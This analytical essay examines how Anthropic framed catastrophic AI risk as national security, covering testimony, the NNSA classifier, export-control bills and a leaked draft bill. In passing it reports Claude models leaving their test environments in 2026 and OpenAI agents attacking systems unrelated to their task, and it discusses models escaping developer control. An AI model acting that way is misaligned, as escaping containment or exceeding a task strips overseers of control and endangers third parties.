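The state transparency laws treat catastrophic AI risk as a matter of public safety. In Washington, where Congress has passed nothing comparable, Anthropic has usually described the same dangers as threats to national security. This got people with little interest in regulating technology companies to listen. The credit Anthropic earns under premise 4 depends on what resulted, because a private briefing or a voluntary partnership can also leave officials feeling that the problem is under control.

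### Biology first

On July 25, 2023, four days after Biden announced the companies' voluntary commitments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. He said bias, misinformation and threats to privacy were already present. Within two to three years, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. Later, autonomous systems might escape human control. He asked the senators to concentrate on the two-to-three-year risks.

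His stated reason was that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" and, although he thought them at least potentially real, were too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly. He suggested that it might be best to deal first with more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". On this view, biological weapons were a danger in their own right, and dealing with them would also help policymakers prepare for the larger long-term risks.

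Amodei's evidence was a six-month study with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that require specialized knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He described the findings only in general terms and offered any senator a more detailed private briefing.

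He wanted Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, with priority given to security risks. Anthropic and other companies had made voluntary commitments on testing within the previous week, but he told senators that these covered only some companies and that legislation could require testing by all of them. He added that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary.

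Senators of both parties responded with alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Fox News carried the warning to a conservative audience. The forecast has a mixed record. The period it covered ended in mid-2026, and that February Holden Karnofsky still placed the evidence on biological weapons in the "grey zone". The clear case came instead from computer security, where Amodei had said in 2023 that similar misuse might be possible.

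### From nuclear secrets to Mythos

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. A private company cannot easily judge whether its model reveals weapons secrets, because it does not know them. By Anthropic's account, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

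The agency could not share its secrets and the company did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at just over 300, so only about 80 were harmless. A test on 80 harmless prompts cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real threats, because almost every conversation in real use is harmless. When Anthropic ran the classifier on live traffic, it flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, which a second system had to clear. It also caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

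The classifier is a real safeguard, but no law required it. Anthropic offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, to adopt "if they choose". The work also had commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners had been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret settings, and Anthropic later cited the classifier when it sought a wider partnership with the Energy Department.

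By March 2025 the company was addressing an administration that wanted American dominance in AI and disliked regulation. In its submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) endorsed that goal and presented safety testing as a way to achieve it. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop security tests with the intelligence agencies, and open classified channels to the frontier developers. It also wanted tighter export controls on chips, including the H20, which Nvidia sold to China. Under its proposal, countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

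In the submission, Anthropic proposed less demanding rules for developers like itself than it had in 2023, when Amodei testified to senators that legislation could require every new model to pass safety tests. The company now said that developers should have to test for critical security risks if there was evidence of them, and that the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. It also called for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027.

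When the plan appeared in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, and welcomed its support for infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing. The company described strict export controls and transparency standards as "crucial next steps". Those requests would have restrained companies, and the administration had been more willing to accept requests that helped developers or expanded the government's own abilities.

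Claude Mythos Preview gave Anthropic much stronger evidence in April 2026. In announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Defense One (2026) reported that the company had briefed senior officials at the federal cybersecurity agency and at CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that it did so even though it was fighting the Pentagon in court. In May it briefed the technology chiefs of federal agencies and then members of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about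 Mythos AI model* (2026) that "the government has to know about this stuff".

In June Amodei wrote that Mythos "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence, and he used it to argue for binding regulation. This evidence was easier to verify than the biology study, for which senators in 2023 had to rely on the company's summary. The roughly 50 organizations that Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* counts as Glasswing's first partners could check for themselves whether a flaw in a web browser was real.

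### What Anthropic gains

The most obvious gain from this framing is Republican support. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Amodei endorsed in June, would restrict exports of advanced chips. Forkast reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Lawfare describes the bill as a bipartisan effort, led by a Republican chairman and praised by the national security establishment, though the White House's AI adviser criticized it and conservative influencers attacked it. General AI regulation had no such majority. In September, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on it "almost unimaginable this year".

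Anthropic can claim credit for only a small part of this support. The government began restricting chip sales during Trump's first term, before the company existed, and most of the bill's backers are worried about China more than about AI catastrophes. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official and a typical witness for their side, defended export controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* as a way to preserve American advantages. These legislators would very probably have pursued chip controls without Anthropic's help.

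There is slightly better evidence that the 2023 testimony reached people who later tried to regulate developers. *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, lists five senators as present, including Richard Blumenthal, Josh Hawley and Amy Klobuchar. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to join a testing program at the Energy Department. A year later Klobuchar was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Ted Cruz. But senators who already cared about AI were more likely to attend, and the prominent academics Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio testified alongside Amodei.

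The security argument also lets Anthropic use existing institutions. The NNSA already had nuclear experts and secure rooms and needed only an agreement, whereas a new AI regulator would need a statute, money and staff. Congress has passed an annual defense bill for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it does not have to win a separate vote. Warner's bill was not attached to the defense bill, and a single objection stopped it.

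Security risks are also easier to test for than the risk of losing control of a model. A weapons expert can judge whether an answer would help someone build a bomb, but Ajeya Cotra pointed out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

### What it may cost

One drawback is secrecy. The public cannot see the NNSA's list of warning signs or what its staff learned in a year of attacking Claude, and the classified channels that Anthropic requested in 2025 would hide more of the evidence. BBB National Programs' distinction between review and accountability matters even more here, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored a bad result if the result is classified.

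Anthropic answers that some of this information is dangerous, and that it has also asked for public transparency rules. Amodei argued in June that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI, and that both need checks. The danger is a good reason to withhold nuclear secrets but a weaker reason to withhold test results, since an agency could announce that a model had failed a test without explaining how to exploit the failure.

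Officials can also use executive power against the company that recommended using it. In 2025 Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, and in June 2026 officials applied export controls to Fable and Mythos. The Washington Examiner op-ed on the company's "doomerism" argued that its lobbying had backfired by triggering "heavy-handed government restrictions". Anthropic had not asked for anything so abrupt, but a company that describes its product as a strategic weapon should expect officials to treat it like one. A statute would at least have set out the grounds for the decision and a way to appeal.

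The security argument also leaves some harms out. In his testimony, Amodei called bias and privacy "certainly important" and then moved on, and he said that the effect on jobs did not fit neatly into any of his categories. He did suggest that mandatory tests could cover bias, privacy and child safety too. His June essay has separate sections on jobs and civil liberties, with proposals such as wage insurance and a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement. So Anthropic has addressed these subjects, but its security briefings focus on other risks.

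For catastrophic risk, the more serious omission is loss of control, which involves no foreign enemy or terrorist. Amodei hoped that work on nearer dangers would be good practice for it. Some of that work does help, such as training government testers and protecting models from theft. But a classifier that screens users' questions does nothing to stop a model from acting on its own, as Claude models did when they left their test environments in 2026. By then Amodei was saying that mandatory tests should cover loss of control, but Congress has made far more progress on chips than on such tests.

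The third drawback is that talk of national security strengthens the argument that regulation would give China the lead. Laffin (2026) makes this argument most bluntly in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*. He thinks the country lacks the shared morality that regulation requires and that the realistic path is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". Cruz also cited the race with China when he blocked Warner's bill. Amodei's own language supports the argument. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. A legislator who believes this has good reason to refuse any rule that causes a delay of even a few months.

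Anthropic has had an answer to the concern that regulation would shrink America's lead in AI since 2023, when Amodei testified that controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". For example, if mandatory testing shortened a 12-month lead by two months and chip controls lengthened it by six, the United States would be 16 months ahead and have safer models.

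The arithmetic is sound, but it may not persuade politicians. Someone who sees AI as the decisive weapon will want to keep all 18 months. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it dropped its promise to pause, so it would be awkward for the company to reject the argument when a senator makes it. Chips also get past the controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) argues, also on security grounds, that the country is best served "when the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology". In his view, selling chips abroad protects the lead.

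### Whom the security measures bind

Officials and legislators have adopted the security argument many times since 2023. The table lists the main federal measures as they stood on December 5, 2026.

| Measure | Whom it binds, or would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023: reports of safety tests | Frontier developers | Repealed January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: mandatory testing | Frontier developers | Not passed |
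| GAIN AI Act: American buyers get advanced chips first | Chipmakers | Dropped from the defense bill, December 2025 |
| AI safety sections of the defense act for 2026 | Military and intelligence agencies | Law since December 2025 |
| Rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip | Chip exporters | Published January 2026 |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026: early access to models | No developer, since access is voluntary | In force |
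| OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts | Makers of chips and chipmaking equipment | Pending in the new defense bill |

Biden's order came closest to what Amodei had asked for three months earlier. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, and set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data than for other models. But the head of the RAND Corporation had given senators a similar warning that March, so Anthropic was one of several groups raising the concern.

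Congress kept some AI security measures in the defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 but dropped another from the same bill. The surviving provisions bind the government rather than AI companies. According to Lawfare, one gives Congress more oversight of the military's autonomous weapons, and others require intelligence agencies to track the safety of their AI systems and set testing standards for common uses.

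The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to countries under an arms embargo, such as China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill (NDAA), according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Two months later, negotiators left it out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* names Nvidia and the White House as its opponents. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

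The security case for the GAIN AI Act was at least as familiar to Congress as the case for the measures that passed. But the act, unlike those measures, would have cost a rich company money, and the president took the company's side. This one comparison cannot show which difference mattered more, but a rule on frontier developers would also cost rich companies money, and Trump would probably take their side too. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says that the administration put the bill's core principles into its H200 rule a month after the bill failed, though a president can withdraw a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

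The chip bills did better in 2026. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed adding them to the new defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. OVERWATCH would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips, and MATCH would restrict the machines that make them. At a hearing the same day, Scott and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both said chip sales endangered national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

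If these bills pass, Congress will have provided Amodei's breathing room without the standards it was meant to make possible. The new duties will fall on Nvidia and on equipment makers such as ASML, while Anthropic will benefit from weaker Chinese competition. Anthropic has argued for both the breathing room and the standards from the start, so this benefit does not make its support insincere, but it earns less credit under premise 4 for supporting restraints on other companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a smaller bill, proposed in October, that would reach AI developers through the Pentagon's purchasing. It combines reporting requirements for large AI contractors with guidance they would not have to follow.

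The safety laws that bind Anthropic in the United States came from three states, which have no responsibility for national defense. The security argument may have influenced their content, since California's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But Congress, which hears most of the security briefings, did not enact rules for developers.

The chip bills also bear on premise 2. On November 30, three days before Scott's endorsement, Nvidia announced that it would make some overseas customers use software that can track its processors, much as the Chip Security Act would require. The bill's sponsors pressed on, and Huang told them that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The voluntary safeguard therefore did not forestall this rule, at least by the time the defense package was nearly complete. But senators distrusted Nvidia and it acted at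 the last minute, so a company they trusted might have satisfied them more easily by acting a year earlier.

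## Whether asking for regulation answers the objection

When accused of making self-governance look adequate, Anthropic can reply that it keeps saying self-governance is inadequate. This is a good defense of the company's intentions. Whether it also defeats premise 1 depends on who hears the requests for regulation, whether they believe them, and what else Anthropic is doing at the time.

### How the requests changed

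In July 2023 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked senators to require safety tests before AI models are released. For the next two years, the company mostly asked for less regulation than that.

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". It wanted a law that made companies publish safety policies, provided some way to check what the companies said, and encouraged policies strong enough to prevent catastrophes. It left open how regulators would encourage strong policies. They might set a standard that every policy had to meet, or compare the policies and press the weakest companies to improve.

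By July 2025 Anthropic had dropped its proposal to encourage stronger policies. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, and to certify that they were following the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal, but a weak framework would carry no penalty. The company argued that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. Its best argument for legislating at all was that companies could otherwise stop making their voluntary disclosures.

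The eighteen months ran out in spring 2026 without a federal law. That June, Amodei said Anthropic had seen transparency as a way to gather evidence. While nobody knew what form the risks would take, he argued, a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Now that the risks were clear, he wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. He added that even stricter rules might be needed if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

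Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* with the essay. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would review the developer's risk report and publish an opinion. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the company's ideas as going "far beyond" anything Washington was seriously considering.

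In September, Amodei (2026) also asked for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

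On November 30 Amodei outlined possible legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Their models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one.
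5. The law must provide a way to pace the frontier, for example by letting a federal center decide when a pause in training is warranted.

### What a request would have to achieve

Statements like these defeat the worry about legitimization only if they meet three conditions:

- They reach the people whom Anthropic's safeguards would otherwise reassure.
- Those people believe them, even though the company has an interest in the outcome.
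- They count for more than the signals that the company's conduct sends.

A hypothetical senator is undecided about a bill to license frontier models and has twenty minutes for AI this week. An Anthropic lobbyist tells her that the company wants regulation. The same day, she sees a photograph of the company's chief executive signing a voluntary pact at the White House.

A legislator might decide that the pact is a stopgap and that the company is asking her to vote for the bill. She might instead decide that a company that thought the matter urgent would have refused to sign, so its request for a law is mostly a polite gesture. Or she might take both the pact and the request at face value, and conclude that responsible people have taken a first step and will come back when they are ready for legislation. This last interpretation is reasonable, and it allows her to put off acting on the bill.

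A general request for regulation does not ask the legislator to support any particular bill. She would find the request much harder to set aside if the lobbyist named the bill, told her that the pact did not replace it, and listed the clauses the company could accept. She could still vote no, but if she cited Anthropic's good conduct as a reason, others could answer that Anthropic had asked her to vote yes.

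### Who hears the requests

Anthropic's evidence of danger has influenced at least one important legislator. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support a comprehensive federal bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. Together they released a draft in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic deserves some credit for this under premise 4, but Trahan was responding to a demonstration of what a model could do. There is no similar evidence that Amodei's warnings about voluntary commitments have changed a legislator's mind.

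Most people learn about Amodei's essays from the news, which does not always report his request for rules prominently. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), in Newsweek, put the request in its headline and reported his warning that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in National Review, also led with the request, although the magazine's summary said that his proposals had "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But someone who saw only the headlines about the company's six-week delay would have learned that Anthropic was being careful and missed the request for rules.

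Lobbyists can avoid this problem by going to legislators directly. But of the requests Anthropic is known to have made to Congress, the one in the most usable form was the text of a bill, and it was for much less than Amodei calls for in his essays.

### Cheap and costly statements

A Lawfare contributor advises policymakers to treat Amodei's views with "healthy skepticism" because he has a large financial stake in Anthropic. A skeptic should ask how likely an insincere company would be to say the same thing.

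Suppose the senator thinks it equally likely that Anthropic wants strict rules or only wants to look as if it does. If a sincere company would ask for regulation nine times out of ten and an insincere one eight times out of ten, the request should raise her confidence in Anthropic's sincerity from 50% to about 53%. Suppose instead that the company backs a costly bill that is about to pass. If a sincere company would do this seven times out of ten and an insincere one only twice, her confidence should rise from 50% to about 78%.

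A company gives up little by asking for regulation in general terms, as the number of companies doing so suggests. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes the blueprint clause by clause. Amodei wrote that month that he was encouraged to see Anthropic's peers adopt its positions. Their agreement may help get a law passed, but it also means that asking for rules does less to distinguish Anthropic from its rivals.

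A company risks little by asking for even demanding regulation if it has no chance of becoming law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A company that knows this can ask for an aviation-style regulator with little risk of getting one. Its support for a rule that is likely to pass and will bind it is better evidence that it wants regulation, and Anthropic's support for the Illinois audits is evidence of this kind.

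Political spending is also more informative than a speech. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. The main opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised about $125 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

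The donation cost Anthropic very little, about 0.07% of the $30 billion it announced the same day that it had raised from investors. But $20 million is a large sum in this area of politics. By Gage's count, all the AI-focused committees that wanted more safety or were hostile to the industry spent a total of $44.4 million on the midterms, though the figures are not directly comparable because a group like Public First Action can also spend money on advertising and lobbying outside elections. The group's stated aims include transparency, chip export controls, and rules to stop people from using AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. These are close to Anthropic's own positions, so the donation shows that the company wants the kind of regulation it prefers, but is weaker evidence that it would accept other kinds.

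The November delay looks more expensive, since Parekh describes it as holding up the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Yet the company's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have been reacting to something else that morning, but they do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much. If caution raises the share price, other companies have a reason to copy it, which is how the Race to the Top is meant to work. But the rise also makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice money for safety.

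Voluntary restraint also has a drawback as evidence of sincerity. A costly delay may persuade the senator that Anthropic means what it says about danger, but it also shows her a company governing itself well, which is the impression critics worry about. Campaign money and support for a specific bill can show sincerity without adding to the safeguards that might make a law look unnecessary.

### The draft bill of October 2026

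On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk that exceeded California's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

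The word "imminent" narrows this power more than the numbers do. Suppose evaluators believe that a model has a 1% chance of helping somebody kill a million people within two years. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, 200 times the threshold, but a court might well decide that such an unlikely and distant danger is not imminent.

The table compares the draft with the framework that Anthropic had published four months earlier.

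| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophe found by the developer or an evaluator, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm thresholds |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court if legislators prefer | A federal court, after the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards and possibly licenses | Evaluators certify themselves |
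| Evaluators' pay | No financial interest in the developer, with government or pooled funding as options | Developers may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Hashim (2026) gave the fullest critique in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

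Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic had already warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework, and suggested that agencies reduce it by rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random. The draft bill nevertheless contained no licenses or other standards for evaluators.

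Anthropic's draft would override the frontier-model rules in California, New York and Illinois law, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Hashim says that the FRONTIER Act would do much the same, so preemption alone does not distinguish the two. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

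The draft had some merits. It would have made outside evaluation compulsory nationwide. Evaluators would have had to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim thought its provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act.

He attributed the draft's weaknesses to a company trying to protect itself from a "capricious" administration. This is plausible. Officials forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, which is a good reason to involve a court and limit what officials can do on their own authority. But it does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why a state court should lose the power to act.

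Anthropic at first defended the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

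The reaction counts somewhat against premise 1. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that now had to defend itself. Safety advocates are among the people most likely to trust Anthropic, but its reputation did not stop them from reading the draft closely, attacking it within days, and campaigning against it. Busy legislators might have been easier to persuade, though, if the draft had stayed confidential.

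### Karpf's charge

A month before the leak, Karpf had argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company would revise them if they got in its way, and that they amount to trusting the industry to regulate itself. He thought Amodei wanted the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 supports this view, since it said the law would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

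The best reply is that a rule can be good even if the company proposing it already complies. Almost any law based on good practice favors the companies that follow it, and a legislature that rejected such laws would have to rely on untried measures. A more useful test is whether Anthropic's proposals would require the company to do something burdensome that it does not do now, and some of them would. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed 14 days. The June framework would let an agency seek to stop the company's releases based on an outsider's findings.

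Karpf's criticism about trusting the industry is only partly right. Even in the September essay Karpf was criticizing, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. But the next step in that plan was for companies to coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Amodei said some of this would need government support, but the companies would still have made many of the rules.

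Karpf's prediction that Anthropic would revise its proposals held up better. The October draft was weaker than the June framework on every subject in the table. In November Amodei moved back toward strict rules, but he described his principles as an early outline, so anyone who wanted to turn Anthropic's views into a bill that month would have found the October draft much easier to use.

Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively. This would avoid letting companies write the rules, but a law against deceiving customers is no substitute for a power to block dangerous models.

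### When the company's conduct points the other way

The White House accord was an unusually direct test of whether Anthropic's words count for more than its conduct. In mid-September Amodei wrote in an essay that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Two weeks later he signed the accord, whose four layers of checks did not limit that pace. When reporters asked about a law, Speaker Johnson, who was already reluctant to legislate, praised the accord's principles, and Amodei's essay does not seem to have concerned him.

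Anthropic's other conduct had a similar effect. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares to the public. A company can believe, without contradiction, that the whole industry should slow down and that stopping alone would achieve little. But that reasoning is hard to explain to someone who mainly sees new models, record fundraising and a signature on a voluntary pact.

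The November announcement was more consistent, because Anthropic accepted a delay while asking for a law. The company could be more consistent still by publicly contradicting any senator who cited its voluntary steps as a reason to vote against a bill. Anthropic would lose some goodwill in Washington by doing this, so an insincere company would be much less likely to do it.

### How a request for rules can reassure people

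People often assume that someone who invites scrutiny has nothing to hide, so a company that asks for regulation may seem more responsible and therefore less in need of it. This could happen even if the company is sincere and everyone believes that it is.

The economists' campaign example shows that small changes could reverse the result. Citizens who valued the safeguards at 45 did not campaign, because a campaign was worth 27.5 and cost 30. Suppose Anthropic's support for the law raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, since opponents can no longer easily say that the law would ruin the industry. The campaign is now worth 30.25, so citizens have a reason to start it. But if that support also makes Anthropic look a little more trustworthy, and citizens raise their estimate of the safeguards from 45 to 46, the campaign is worth only 29.7 and they still do not start it.

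If citizens take the company at its word, their estimate should fall. If it falls below 40, they would campaign even without better odds. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by telling one group about a company's safeguards, telling another group about the same safeguards and the company's request for binding rules, and asking both about a strict law. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

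Amodei's November essay could leave readers convinced that Congress has to act, or relieved that a leading company has started without waiting for Congress. He sets out what the law should require and then describes the steps Anthropic has taken toward following the same principles voluntarily, steps it hopes "to formalize over time". He also writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small".

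A weak law can reassure people too. In 2024 Anthropic argued that enforceable regulation was important because "society will demand reassurance" that companies were keeping their promises. A law that required checks on whether companies kept their promises could satisfy that demand without making the promises any stronger. Under the October draft, companies could have told the public that independent experts had evaluated their models, although those experts had certified themselves and the companies might have paid them. Many legislators who voted for the draft would have believed they had dealt with the problem, and the states would have lost much of their power to do more.

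## Leading firms that backed regulation of their own industries

Before Anthropic, America's largest meatpackers, DuPont, Philip Morris and Facebook all asked for rules on their own industries, and each had something to gain. One of the resulting laws benefited the public greatly, but the benefits of the others are much less clear, so a company's motive is a poor guide to the value of the rule it supports.

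### How a company can profit from regulation

When a company backs regulation of its own industry, the usual worry is regulatory capture, which Trump's adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) traces the idea to the historian Gabriel Kolko and the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman. On this view, companies seek rules that keep competitors out or raise competitors' costs, and politicians supply those rules in return for votes and campaign money. The public rarely resists, because a rule that costs each household a few dollars may be worth millions to one company.

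Capture can also happen after a law passes, since regulators need information from the companies and may hope to work for them later. Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* describes an early case of industry pressure on a regulator. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who enforced the food law of 1906, seemed likely to ban saccharin, and food makers complained that he would also ban two preservatives. In January 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt, who used saccharin himself, gave disputed questions to a new board and appointed the discoverer of saccharin to lead it.

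Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. They model a dominant company with many small rivals. When a rule makes production more expensive for the rivals, they supply less and the market price rises. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, it gains when

*k* × Δ*MC* > Δ*AC*

where Δ*MC* is the increase in what it costs rivals to make one more unit, Δ*AC* is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, and *k* is the share of the rivals' extra cost that ends up in the price. That share is

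*k* = 1 / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *m*) × *f*))

where *m* is the dominant company's market share, and *e* and *f* measure how strongly customers' purchases and rivals' supply respond to price.

Suppose a testing rule costs the dominant company $2 per unit and its rivals $10. The dominant company has half the market, and a 1% price increase makes rivals supply 1% more and customers buy 0.5% less. In this case *k* is one half, so the price rises by $5 and the dominant company earns an extra $3 per unit. If customers would instead buy 4.5% less, *k* is one tenth, so the price rises by $1 and the company earns $1 less per unit.

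A company that already does the testing pays almost nothing extra, so it can profit even when *k* is small. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard can shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. Customers usually lose from the higher price, unless the rule also makes the product more attractive to them. But the model leaves out harm to anyone else. If some AI companies have lower costs because they skip precautions against a catastrophe, a good safety law should raise those costs.

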